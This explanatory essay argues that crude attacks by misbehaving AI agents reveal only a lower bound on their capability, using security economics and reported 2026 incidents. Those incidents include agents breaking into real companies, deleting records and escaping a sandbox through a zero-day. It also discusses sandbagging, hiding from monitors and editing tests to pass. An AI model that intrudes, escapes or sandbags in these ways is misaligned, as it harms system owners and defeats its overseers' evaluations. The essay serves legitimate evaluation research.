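# Why early misbehaving AI agents will likely look crude, and what that hides

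## What a crude attack can and cannot tell an observer

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little or no human oversight, using tools to run commands, open web pages and write files. During security tests in 2026, agents running on Claude, a family of AI models from the company Anthropic, broke into the real computer systems of three organisations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the agents used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and services that required no login, and did not exploit any complex flaws. By the time of the report, Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

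A model that breaks in by guessing passwords can probably do more than that. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that in August, the same summer as the break-ins, Claude made a major advance on a 167-year-old mathematical problem after about 650 failed ideas. Skill in mathematics is not skill in breaking into computers, and the model that did the mathematics may not have been one of those that broke in. Still, anyone who judged Claude models by the break-ins alone would have underestimated their general ability.

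All three break-ins began as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a participant has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of secret information, the flag. Evaluators use these exercises to measure hacking skill and usually run them in a sandbox, an enclosure that limits what an AI system can affect, for instance by cutting off the internet. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access. They did have it because of a misconfiguration, so no model needed any skill to get out. A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed an escape by its own models. In that case, the models left their test environment by exploiting a zero-day, a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about and that has no fix yet. They then reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets.

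### The agent, the method and the defences

A misbehaving agent is an AI system acting through tools that does something its operators did not authorise, whatever the cause. Anthropic had told its models to attack fictional targets but had not authorised attacks on real companies, so the models that attacked them misbehaved even if they thought the companies were part of the exercise. The term is therefore wider than misalignment, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines as an AI's tendency to act against people's intentions, values or norms. It excludes malicious use, such as a thief ordering an agent to empty a bank account, because the agent is doing what its operator wants.

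Irregular, the security firm that worked with Anthropic on the tests, distinguishes between an agent that an outside attacker exploits as a way in and an agent that is itself the threat. Both misbehave in the sense used here, since no operator authorised what they did. But when an outsider steers the agent, the method may reflect the outsider's skill much more than the agent's.

Sophistication is the skill, novelty and effort a method needs. It ranges from guessing a weak password, near the low end, to finding an unknown flaw, near the high end. A method can need a lot of one ingredient and little of another. For example, one of Anthropic's models scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it broke into one using well-known techniques, which took a lot of effort but hardly any novelty.

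Calling a method crude means that it is unsophisticated, and implies nothing about the harm it does or the agent that used it. Crude methods can do a great deal of damage. In one of the 2026 incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, according to Anthropic's fuller assessment that September. A sophisticated method can also be harmless, as when a model finds a new software flaw during a benchmark such as CyberGym in a properly sealed environment.

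An attack's technical sophistication is also separate from whether the agent tries to conceal it. An agent can use an advanced exploit in full view of its monitors, or steal a password and conceal the theft. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, rates incidents separately for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and deceptiveness (the steps it took to avoid detection or hide evidence).

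An agent's capability ceiling is the most sophisticated thing it can do when it tries fully and has the resources. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, say that a model has a capability, roughly, if it would usually succeed at it if it tried, barring unfavourable conditions. But someone reading the log of a real break-in rarely knows how hard the agent was trying. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes a related distinction between competence (having a capability) and performance (showing it successfully), and a log contains only performance.

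Evaluators try to close that gap through elicitation, which is testing that aims to bring out the most a model can do. But *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) said that existing tests could not yet rule out that a model has a given harmful capability.

Propensity here means how often the agent misbehaves when it has the chance. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) uses the word more broadly, for anything a system tends to do, and builds on earlier work that measured traits such as risk aversion and introversion. In either sense, propensity differs from capability. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give the example of a model that could teach someone to develop a bioweapon but refrains from doing so.

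Capability and propensity to misbehave also do not predict each other well across models. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared models' scores for risky behaviour with their ratings on LMArena, a widely used ranking of general language ability, and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between ability and safety. The ranking does not measure hacking skill, and the models date from 2025 or before, so the result is a reason to avoid guessing one quantity from the other, but it may not hold generally. An observer who saw an agent make ten password guesses instead of one would raise their estimate of its propensity but be just as uncertain about the most it can do.

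Required sophistication is a property of the target: the sophistication of the simplest method that would succeed against its defences. If an administrator has left a weak password on a database, the required sophistication is very low, however able the attacking agent is. People easily confuse it with the sophistication of the method the agent used, because the two are the same whenever an attacker picks the simplest method that works. They differ when an attacker uses a rare exploit on a system that a password guess would have opened.

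### Five explanations of crude behaviour

An observer who knows only that an agent broke the rules by crude means has at least five explanations to consider.

1. The agent could do no better, so the method lay at or near its capability ceiling.
2. Nothing better was needed, and the agent followed least effort, the tendency to choose the cheapest method expected to work.
3. Observers noticed only the crude cases, an instance of detection bias, the distortion that arises because some misbehaviour is easier to notice than other misbehaviour.
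4. The agent chose to look crude.
5. The agent was not attacking anything but made a mistake.

More than one explanation for a crude attack can hold in a single case, and an observer often can't tell them apart from a log. Against a weak password, an agent capable only of crude attacks leaves the same traces as a more capable agent that uses the simplest method that works. Their behaviour differs only against stronger defences, where the first agent fails and the second may escalate to a more sophisticated method.

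METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of them the agent both overreached and deceived, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. In none did an agent effectively disable its monitors or erase the evidence from its logs. This is somewhat reassuring about the listed cases, but the list includes only incidents that somebody caught and reported to METR or the public, and METR acknowledges that much more severe ones may have gone unnoticed or unreported.

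An agent might look crude on purpose for more than one reason. Bengio and colleagues define sandbagging as performing below one's capabilities on evaluations, possibly to avoid further scrutiny or restrictions. METR's notion of deceptiveness includes choosing an approach because it carries less risk of getting caught. A login with a stolen password, for example, may look more like an employee at work than an unusual exploit does. The 2026 break-ins offer little support for this explanation, because Anthropic found that Claude never tried to hide evidence of its actions.

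Mistakes are common enough to belong on the list. *Agents of Chaos* documents eleven case studies in which agents, among other things, obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and took destructive actions on the systems they ran on. An agent can do all of that without trying to attack anyone.

Even with full transcripts, it is hard to tell an attack from a mistake. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had treated real systems as parts of a simulation. By September its researchers had rerun parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. They now saw recklessness in pursuit of the task and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. The company conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based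 on what Claude said it believed.

In Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*, Aviv Nahum, who heads the firm Above Security, attributed the Anthropic and OpenAI incidents to "preventable security mistakes" rather than rebellion by the models. That explains how the agents got the opportunity, but not how much they could have done against better defences.

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the task's designer did not intend, and it does not fit neatly into either "attack" or "mistake". It can involve breaking into a computer but does not have to. For example, a model asked to write a program that passes certain tests might edit the tests instead. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) separates several mechanisms, including exploiting visible test cases, manipulating the environment in which the program runs, and neglecting qualities that nobody measures, and warns against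 combining them into one rate. It also cites a benchmark on which the model DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a variant with further reinforcement learning, in 13.9%. The comparison covers only one model family under one test protocol, but it suggests that training can change how often a model takes such shortcuts. It does not show how sophisticated a shortcut either model could have found.

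### What security economics studies

The idea that a crude method may reflect weak defences draws on security economics, the study of how costs and incentives shape the security of systems. Ross Anderson's early paper *Why Information Security is Hard* argues that insecurity owes at least as much to perverse incentives as to a lack of technical measures. *Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Schneier, 2005) gives cash machines as an example. In countries such as the United Kingdom and the Netherlands, poor regulation let banks pass on the cost of fraud, so they had too little reason to pay for better defences, though they could have built them. *The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore) describes how the field had by then spread from bugs, spam and phishing to the politics of digital rights management.

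*Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models an attacker who weighs effort against gain. If a successful breach is worth *G* and each unit of effort costs *c*, a rational attacker never puts in more than *G/c* units. If even that much effort would yield less than one expected breach, the attacker does not attack. Against weaker systems, the best level of effort in the model never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37%, of *G/c*. An observer who assumed that the attacker had used all the effort available would underrate it by a wide margin. The result assumes a rational, risk-neutral attacker, and the model does not address whether effort has a comparable cost for an AI agent.

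### What "early" means

The early period is the first years when agents act with real access while most owners still defend their systems against human attackers of ordinary skill. It depends on both the agents and the defences, so no particular date or level of model ability defines it.

For a long time, system owners could reasonably defend only against attackers of ordinary skill. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) points out that most attackers could not exploit a new vulnerability until someone packaged an exploit for them. Owners also counted on having time to install a fix once a flaw became known, or on keeping its details secret. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) argues that neither assumption still holds, because AI agents now rival and sometimes surpass elite human hackers and work at machine speed.

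Even if that is right, owners will not all replace their defences at the same time. A bank may harden its systems within months while a small firm keeps the same password for years, so the early period will end at different times for different targets. In the meantime, very capable agents will keep encountering systems that a much weaker attacker could also have entered.

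## Why success by simple means gives only a lower bound on capability

An agent that gets in with a guessed password has had no occasion to do anything harder. The argument for reading crude incidents this way has four steps:

1. An agent with several workable methods tends to use the cheapest.
2. Present defences often leave a cheap method open.
3. So capable and less capable agents will often behave alike.
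4. So success by crude means reveals little about an agent's capability ceiling.

People who study human hackers have made much the same argument. The Belfer Center's *The Legend of Sophistication in Cyber Operations* argues that skilled groups have good reason to save their best tools and use the simplest one that will do, which it calls "conservation of sophistication". Public tools cost less, need less training and make it harder for investigators to work out who is behind an attack. The Equation group, which was probably part of the US National Security Agency, had code that hid in a hard drive's firmware and survived even if the owner wiped the drive. Researchers believe the group used it only five times.

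The claim that agents use the easiest method needs evidence from cases where the agent had a real choice. A researcher would have to establish that the agent can carry out an advanced attack, give it a target that a simple attack would also open, and record which one it picks. Crude incidents alone aren't enough evidence, because nobody knows what else those agents could have done. There is some evidence that human attackers prefer easier methods. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, found that attackers who target large numbers of machines put off building new exploits while the old ones still bring satisfactory results. Their model doesn't cover groups that pick a few valuable targets and prepare for each.

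Whether the tendency carries over to AI agents depends partly on how much effort an advanced attack takes them. For people, much of that effort is the skilled work of developing an exploit. If a model can find a new flaw in minutes, it saves little by trying passwords first, so it may have less reason to prefer simple methods.

The right evidence for the claim about defences would be a survey that tried only crude methods on a representative sample of systems and counted how many gave way. Incident reports are a poor substitute, because most of them describe systems that somebody did get into. Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher quoted in Willison (2026), believes that an open-weights model from 2025 (one that anybody can download) could hack into most networks if somebody built the right testing software around it. This is an informed opinion rather than a measurement. But an agent that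 can use any system as its target needs far fewer weak systems than that, and the Anthropic model that scanned roughly 9,000 systems had to find only one.

If both claims hold, attackers of very different ability will leave similar traces. In 2015, hackers broke into the British telecoms company TalkTalk using SQL injection, an old technique in which an attacker enters database commands into a web form and the site runs them. Police arrested three teenagers and a 20-year-old, according to the Belfer Center. In 2026, an internal Anthropic research model used SQL injection to break into a company's web application. An investigator could not tell these attackers apart by technique alone. Guitton and Korzak (2013), in *The Sophistication Criterion For Attribution*, likewise warned that an attack's sophistication may not be enough to determine where it came from. An evaluator could test this by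 having models of different, known ability attack the same weak target and asking someone to tell them apart from the logs.

An agent's success by simple means doesn't show the upper limit of its capability. This conclusion needs no further evidence, because if capable and weak agents are equally likely to succeed this way, seeing it happen can't help tell them apart. In practice the two likelihoods will differ somewhat, by an amount that depends on the target.

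### Ceiling and required sophistication

Call the agent's capability ceiling *C* and the required sophistication of its target *D*, and put both on one scale, say from 1 to 10. An agent that follows least effort then behaves in one of two ways:

- If *C* is at least *D*, the agent gets in, and an observer sees a method of level *D*.
- If *C* is below *D*, the agent fails or does not try.

Here is what two agents would do at three targets, with invented levels:

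| Target | *D* | Agent with *C* = 3 | Agent with *C* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database with a default password | 1 | Gets in at level 1 | Gets in at level 1 |
| Server with a well-known, unfixed flaw | 3 | Gets in at level 3 | Gets in at level 3 |
| Server that only a new flaw would open | 8 | Fails or does not try | Gets in at level 8 |

An observer who saw only the database and the server with the well-known flaw would have identical records for the two agents. Neither agent changes from one row to the next; the level of the method rises because the targets get harder. A success at *D* therefore shows only that *C* is at least *D*.

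Security analysts have long described skilled attackers as fitting their methods to the target. TaoSecurity's *What Is APT and What Does It Want?* (2010) defined an "advanced" adversary as one that can use an ordinary public exploit or research new vulnerabilities and write its own exploits, "depending on the target's posture".

The model is a simplification. Real methods can't all be ranked on one scale, since an agent may be good at finding software flaws and bad at impersonating an employee. Agents also sometimes use a more sophisticated method than they need. The lower bound is then the level of the method they used, which is higher than *D*. OpenAI's models used a zero-day to leave their test environment, so they were able to find and exploit such a flaw, even if somebody had also left an easier way out. A lucky success supports a weaker claim, because it doesn't show that the agent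 would usually succeed.

A failure proves that *C* is below *D* only if the agent tried fully and had the resources it needed. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) points out that even a developer that works hard at elicitation gets only a lower bound on capability, because someone else with better software around the model or more computing power may get more out of it.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a more formal reason. It assumes that the evaluator and the system under test can each tell some inputs apart but not others. If the system can draw every distinction that the evaluator can, it can answer as though it could draw no finer ones, and the evaluator can't detect this from its answers. If the system misses a distinction that the evaluator draws, it must give the same answer to two inputs that call for different ones, and an evaluator who tests both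 will notice. Behavioural tests can therefore show that a system draws a distinction, but they can't show that it doesn't unless the system cooperates.

The proof concerns telling inputs apart, which is necessary but not sufficient for a skill such as hacking. It is also motivated mainly by the risk that a system hides its abilities on purpose, but an agent that takes the easy route leaves the same gap in the evidence without hiding anything.

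### A scale that stops at 100 kg

Statisticians call a measurement censored when they know only that the true value lies beyond some limit. A bathroom scale that stops at 100 kg shows the same reading for someone who weighs 100 kg and someone who weighs 140 kg, so both should be recorded as "at least 100 kg". A clinic that recorded exactly 100 kg for everyone who reached the limit would underestimate its patients' average weight, and weighing more patients on the same scale would not correct the error.

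In the model above, each target is like a bathroom scale that can't read higher than *D*. A default password has a *D* of 1, so a break-in there looks the same for every agent whose ceiling *C* is at least 1. A scale gives the exact weight of anyone below its limit, but a failed break-in shows only that *C* is below *D*. Since no single target can give an exact value for *C*, an observer has to bracket it between the hardest target the agent can enter and the easiest one it can't.

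Suppose an observer initially thinks an agent's capability ceiling is equally likely to be any level from 1 to 10, for an average of 5.5. A success at level 1 rules out none of these values, so the average should stay at 5.5. An observer who read the success as an exact measurement would put the ceiling at 1, which is 4.5 levels below that average. A success at level 8 would rule out levels 1 to 7 and raise the average to 9.

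Tests of AI models have the same problem when their tasks are too easy. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current set of tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6, the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Understanding AI explains that the model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so it was difficult to put an upper bound on its abilities. Adding hard tasks helps. In January, METR (2026) expanded its task set, including raising the number of tasks that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31, and got tighter estimates for recent models.

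Real break-ins are a worse test of capability than METR's, because nobody chooses the targets to be informative. Detection bias is also a problem, since failed attempts may leave no record.

### How far one incident should move an estimate

A worked example shows how much depends on the defences. All the figures in it are invented.

Suppose an observer thinks that there is a 30% chance that an agent is highly capable and a 70% chance that it is weak. A weak agent always uses crude means, because it has no others. At a target where a cheap method works, a highly capable agent also uses crude means 95% of the time. The observer then sees the agent use crude means. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the agent is highly capable is now

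0.30 × 0.95 / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 1) = 0.285 / 0.985 ≈ 29%.

The estimate has hardly moved. Now take a target where crude means fail. A highly capable agent would usually escalate there and would stick to crude means only 20% of the time. If the observer sees the agent stick to them, the chance that it is highly capable becomes

0.30 × 0.20 / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 1) = 0.06 / 0.76 ≈ 8%.

The two logs may list the same guessed passwords and old exploits, but the log from the well-defended target is stronger evidence of limited capability, because a capable agent would probably have used an advanced method there. Before looking, the observer should have expected an advanced method in only 1.5% of cases at the weak target (0.30 × 0.05), but in 24% at the strong one (0.30 × 0.80). The observer therefore learns little from seeing only simple methods at the weak target.

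Exam designers know that a correct answer to an easy question is little evidence of high ability, because even a modest test-taker would be expected to get it right. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) compares two models that both answered 83.3% of the questions correctly, though one did better on the hard questions and the other on the easy ones. Item response theory, the statistical method used there, therefore gave them substantially different ability estimates. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses the same framework to show that a question is most informative when its difficulty is close to the ability of the model taking the test. Exploiting a weak password is very easy for a model that can find new software flaws, so its success at this is little evidence of how capable it is.

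The 20% figure matters most in the example and is also the hardest to estimate. If a capable agent would stick to crude means 60% of the time even after they failed, the posterior would be about 20% rather than 8%. Anyone drawing a conclusion from an agent's failure to escalate therefore needs some idea of how often capable agents escalate.

### The defences an agent believes in

So far *D* has stood for the actual defences, but an agent chooses its method according to what it believes the defences are. Human hackers do the same. *How Professional Hackers Understand Protected Code while Performing Attack Tasks* (2017) found that hackers continuously estimate how much effort an attack would take and compare it with their expected chance of success.

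Those expectations can be wrong. *Evaluating Attacker Risk Behavior in an Internet of Things Ecosystem* (2021) models attackers who don't know their defender and choose a strategy based on its expected value and their appetite for risk. When detection rates turned out higher than expected, risk-averse attackers were less satisfied with their earlier choice, while risk-seeking attackers were more satisfied. So an attacker's choice of method may reflect its beliefs and attitude to risk as well as its skill.

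An agent that overestimates a system's defences may use an advanced exploit where a password would have worked, revealing more of its ability than it needed to. Or it may give up on a system it could have entered and look weaker than it is. An agent that underestimates the defences will try passwords first and fail. That failure is weak evidence of limited ability, since the agent had no reason yet to try anything better. Its behaviour after it learns that passwords don't work is more informative.

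An agent's beliefs may matter a good deal in capture-the-flag exercises, where a participant has reason to expect that the organisers left a way in. An agent that expects this might keep looking for an easy opening longer than it would elsewhere.

Asking an agent what it believed is not a reliable way to find out. In Anthropic's reruns of the incident transcripts, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often when it saw added clues that the attack was unauthorised. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, yet making it clearer that its surroundings were real did not meaningfully change its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

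Those experiments varied how real the surroundings looked and whether the agent had permission. A similar experiment could keep the defences the same, change what the agent reads about them, and test whether the agent changes its method.

### More frequent does not mean more skilled

A crude incident can be good reason for alarm even when it reveals nothing new about an agent's skill. Suppose an operator expects an agent to break the rules in one run out of 10,000, then finds that it did so in 3 of the first 100, each time using a password that someone had left in a file. The operator should sharply raise their estimate of how often the agent will break the rules, but not their estimate of the most it can do, because they already knew it could read a password from a file.

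In Anthropic's follow-up tests, Mythos 5 was willing to commit a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time in a simulated version of one of the exercises, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. This is a large difference in how often the models misbehave, but we can't infer from it which of the three is the best hacker. Anthropic is also cautious about how far results from a simulation apply to the real world.

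*PropensityBench* found only a weak link between capability and propensity, so there is little reason to revise an estimate of one because the other has changed. But an observer can mistake one for the other. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) measured traits such as risk aversion and found that, among systems with similar capabilities, differences in these traits predictably affected how well they did on tasks. A cautious agent that abandons an attack halfway may therefore look like one that didn't know how to finish it.

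Propensity matters to a system's defenders even if the agent's maximum capability stays the same. An agent that tries weak passwords ten times as often will, other things being equal, cause roughly ten times as many break-ins on systems that have them.

### A long run of crude incidents

The claim that success by simple means gives only a lower bound on capability is hardest to accept after many incidents. Suppose an agent attacks 40 companies over several months, using nothing more advanced than guessed passwords and well-known exploits. It gets into 30 of them and fails against the other 10, which have good defences. After 40 attempts, it seems reasonable to say that the agent has shown what it can do.

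The 30 successes are weaker evidence of low capability than their number suggests. With the figures from the worked example, 30 independent successes would lower the chance that the agent is highly capable from 30% to about 8%, roughly as much as a single case of the agent sticking to crude means against a well-defended target. But the incidents are probably not independent. A capable agent with a settled habit of taking the easy route would take it all 30 times, so the later successes would add almost nothing to the earlier ones.

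If a crude method got into a company, breaking in required little sophistication, even if the company had a reputation for good security, as some of the 30 did. One of the firms that Claude Mythos 5 broke into was a security company. Its scanner had installed and run the model's malicious software package, and Anthropic believes the scanner treated packages from that source as safe to install.

The 10 failures are much stronger evidence. On the same figures, two failures would bring the chance of high capability below 2%. But those figures are based on the assumption that a capable agent would usually escalate, and it may have had no reason to. Least effort applies to the choice of target as well as method, so an agent with 30 easier companies within reach may just move on. The 10 failures may also share one cause, such as a limit on how long the agent could run, in which case they provide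 little more evidence than one failure would.

A long run gives an observer more evidence than just how sophisticated the methods are. The Belfer Center suggests looking at how fast the intruders work, how many basic mistakes they make and how ambitious the operation is. With AI agents, speed is a poor guide, because even a weak model can type commands faster than a person. Mistakes can mislead too. Mythos 5 took the 2026 date on the systems' calendars as proof that its environment was staged, though it was capable enough to publish a working malicious package and use the credentials it collected. How ambitious the operation is may be more useful, since even an agent that gets in with a password may need skill to do something difficult once inside.

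Crude behavior is strong evidence of limited capability when an agent has one assigned target, plenty of time and clear signs that its method isn't working, and still doesn't change course. Penetration tests, in which the operator asks the agent to break in, come close to these conditions. *AEGIS* (2026) compared several such agents with what a skilled human tester would typically have done. One of them, Cochise, kept working on weaknesses that yielded little instead of looking at other machines. It also rejected an exploit without trying it because the version number didn't match, though the exploit might have worked. Since Cochise was making little progress, it isn't plausible that it kept to this approach because it had no need to do better.

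An agent's limit may lie in the software around the model. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) describes an attempt on a practice machine in which the model failed 47 times with different word lists and rules and never considered the flaw that would have got it further. The paper attributes this to a degraded context, meaning that the model had lost effective use of what it had seen earlier in the session. It also reports that the agent PentestGPT explored 3.2 lines of attack on average and spent 12.4 steps on each before changing course, while a redesigned version explored 7.8 and changed course after 5.1 steps. Someone who had watched only the original could have described its behavior correctly, but would have had to reassess the agent once somebody rebuilt the software around the model.

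## What security economics found about attackers' choices

People who attack computers in bulk often use the same exploit (code that takes advantage of a particular flaw) for years. The work-averse attacker model, built by Allodi and colleagues, explains why an attacker might leave a new method unused. They built it to replace a common assumption among security planners that if an attacker can exploit a flaw, one eventually will. The model covers only attackers who don't much mind which machines they get into.

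### Why an attacker might wait

Developing a reliable exploit takes skilled work, which the attacker has to do before the exploit earns anything. Keeping an old exploit in use takes very little work by comparison. Mostly the attacker has to change how the malicious file looks so that antivirus software doesn't recognise it, and a program can do that in minutes.

An old exploit also loses its value slowly, because owners can take more than six months to patch 90% of the vulnerable machines. Until they do, a second exploit for the same software is a poor investment, since the attacker can already enter most of the machines it would open. An attacker who waits keeps most of the income and delays paying for a new exploit.

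The model turns this into a waiting time, *T*, before the attacker builds the new exploit. In simplified notation, the main equation of Allodi and colleagues is

*T* = (1/δ) × log(*F*/*r* − *M* × δ/(λ + δ)).

*F* is the fixed cost of building the exploit and *r* is the revenue from one machine, so *F*/*r* is the number of machines the attacker needs to recover the cost. *M* is the number of machines the new exploit would open that the old ones don't. λ is the rate at which owners install fixes, and δ is the rate at which the attacker discounts future income. The fraction δ/(λ + δ) is less than 1 because owners will start fixing the additional machines too. The attacker waits longer if the exploit costs more to build, and waits less if each machine brings in more or the exploit opens more new machines.

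As an invented example, suppose that an exploit costs as much as 10,000 machines bring in and would open 12,000 new machines, and that λ equals δ, so the fraction is one half. The expression in brackets is then 10,000 − 6,000 = 4,000. If the exploit cost 30% less, the expression would fall to 1,000 and the wait would be about 17% shorter. If it cost just under 40% less, the expression would fall to 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the attacker would build the exploit at once.

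So a fairly small further drop in the cost of exploits can remove the attacker's reason to wait. Allodi and colleagues treat the all-powerful attacker of older models as the special case in which exploits cost almost nothing. An AI agent that could write exploits very cheaply would be close to that case.

The equation is better for identifying what lengthens or shortens the wait than for estimating how long it lasts. Allodi and colleagues inferred a wait of at least 100 to 400 days using discount rates of 1% to 20% from general economic research, but they could not observe the rates attackers actually use.

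The idea goes back to Allodi and Massacci's 2015 conference paper, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*. In that simpler version, an exploit's value is the number of machines it gives access to times the revenue from each, minus the exploit's cost. The attacker builds a new exploit only if it is worth more than the existing ones would still bring in.

### Testing the model on attack records

The 2021 paper derives three predictions about mass attackers. They will use only one flaw per version of a program, they will mostly pick flaws that are easy to exploit, and they will be slow to start using new ones.

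The data came from the security company Symantec and covered more than a million computers whose users had agreed to share it. Symantec's software recognises attacks by their signatures, the patterns typical of a particular attack. There were 1,573 distinct signatures, although the paper's title mentions two million. The 2.3 million observations describe pairs of successive attacks on similar machines, including the time between the two attacks and whether both used the same flaw.

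The prediction of one flaw per version held up fairly well. In all four types of software, the later attack most often reused the same flaw. Attacks on a new flaw in the same version were the rarest kind for browser plug-ins such as Flash, as the model predicts, but for server software they were about as common as attacks on a new flaw in a different version.

Internet Explorer at first contradicted the prediction, but only because of one pair of flaws. The published exploit for one flaw was essentially a rearranged copy of the exploit for the other, so it had taken almost no work to make. This is consistent with the model, although explaining an exception afterwards is weaker support than predicting it would have been.

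The evidence that attackers pick easy flaws is the weakest of the three. A direct test would compare the share of easy flaws among those attacked with their share among all known flaws. Allodi and colleagues instead ran a regression on the number of machines attacked. When the later flaw was easy to exploit, that number was about 20% to 38% lower, depending on the statistical method. The model predicts this, because a cheap exploit needs fewer victims to cover its cost, but there could be other reasons.

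Attackers were slow to move to different flaws. Among pairs of attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% of the later attacks still used the same flaw as the earlier one. It took about 800 days before a machine was more likely to face an attack on a different flaw than on the same one.

In the 2015 paper, which covered 120 flaws, the median time before an attack on a new flaw was 454 days for plug-ins, 214 for Internet Explorer and 117 for servers. Allodi and Massacci suggest that attackers had to replace their exploits sooner where owners updated their software more often. But they had no data on how often owners updated, and the difference between servers and Internet Explorer was only marginally significant.

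These delays also fit the 2021 equation badly. In that equation, all else equal, faster patching lengthens the wait for a new exploit, because owners also patch against the new exploit sooner. In the 2015 version, faster patching shortens the wait, because the old exploit loses its effectiveness sooner. If owners do patch servers fastest, the delays fit the simpler 2015 version better.

The study has broader limits that matter more for judging an attacker's ability. Its model explains only about 10% of the variation in how many machines were attacked. The records are from 2009 to 2012 and contain only attacks that Symantec's software could recognise, so brand-new exploits are probably underrepresented.

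The researchers also could not link attacks to individual attackers, so the slow turnover might reflect a shortage of skill rather than a wish to save effort. Perhaps only a handful of people could write exploits, and everybody else used their work. Allodi and colleagues think this unlikely, because many sellers compete in underground markets for exploits, but acknowledge that their data can't rule it out. So the largest data set on the question, like a single crude break-in, doesn't settle whether attackers lacked skill or were saving effort.

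The same is true of the number of flaws that attackers use. According to the 2021 paper, attacks on the web used 100 of the 50,000 flaws in public databases, or 0.2%, based on research published in 2014. AI tools that help write exploits may have raised the share since then. Even at the time, the figure did not measure how many flaws attackers were able to exploit, because some of the rest may have been in software that hardly anybody used.

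### Why most weaknesses go unused

Most internet users come to no harm in a given year, even though they ignore much of the security advice they get. Security experts often say that a system is only as safe as its weakest link, but if that fully explained who gets harmed, most of these users would be in constant trouble.

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) argues that someone who attacks huge numbers of people needs a method that is profitable on average across everyone they try it on. Some people use their dog's name as their bank password, and an attacker who knew the name could get in. But learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts it unlocked were worth.

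Herley developed the argument in a later article, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, which divides attacks by how their costs grow with the number of targets. Fraudulent email scales because sending it to twice as many people costs hardly any more. Attacks that depend on researching each victim don't scale, because researching twice as many victims costs about twice as much. Herley's advice to anyone whose attack scales is "you attack everyone as often as possible", according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*.

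An attacker whose method doesn't scale must first find the people worth attacking, which is hard. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs at least one attempt in 20 to succeed. The attacker then needs a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among the people worth attacking as among everyone else. By comparison, by the article's figures, a positive mammogram is only about 14 times as likely for a woman with breast cancer as for one without.

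Even attackers who break in may make little money. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need accomplices to pass the money on, and each accomplice is useful only once or twice before the transfers start being reversed. The owners of a network of hijacked computers that sent about a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned just $2.7 million.

Someone who skips a weakness may therefore still be able to exploit it. But two points in the argument apply only partly to AI agents. An agent that breaks into a database to finish a task doesn't need to make money from the access, because the access may be all it needs. And Herley classed any attack that people could not fully automate as one that doesn't scale. If agents can research each victim cheaply, some attacks that used to lose money may become profitable.

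### What attackers did when Microsoft blocked macros

If attackers use easy methods by choice, many of them should find another method when an easy one stops working. Microsoft provided a good test in 2022, when it began to block macros, which are small programs inside Office documents. Criminals had long emailed documents with malicious macros and persuaded people to switch them on. According to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*, anyone who opens such a file from the internet now sees a banner saying that Office has blocked the macros.

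Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* found that the use of macro attachments in the email campaigns the company analysed fell by about 66% between October 2021, when Microsoft announced the first of the changes, and June 2022. Over the same period, the number of campaigns using Windows shortcuts or container files, which bundle other files together, rose by nearly 175%. According to CyberScoop (2023), macros had almost disappeared from Proofpoint's data by early 2023.

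The new methods were not much more sophisticated than the old one. Windows marks files that come from the internet, and Office checks for the mark when deciding whether to block a macro. If a criminal puts the document in a container file, the container gets the mark but the document inside doesn't. A security company had already described several ways around the mark to help professional testers, so criminals didn't have to work them out.

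A few groups used new techniques first, and others copied them. Cybersecurity Dive reports that use of HTML smuggling, which hides malicious code inside a web page attached to an email, rose sharply from June 2022. Two known groups used it at first, and others took it up after October. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* describes a general pattern in which one group adopts a technique and several more follow within weeks or months. It adds that some of the more sophisticated groups have the time and money to develop and test their own methods.

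In 2023, IBM saw the newer methods, HTML smuggling and disk images (a kind of container file), decline in turn as groups moved towards links and PDF files. Links and PDFs are hardly more advanced than macros, so attackers sometimes changed methods without adopting more advanced ones.

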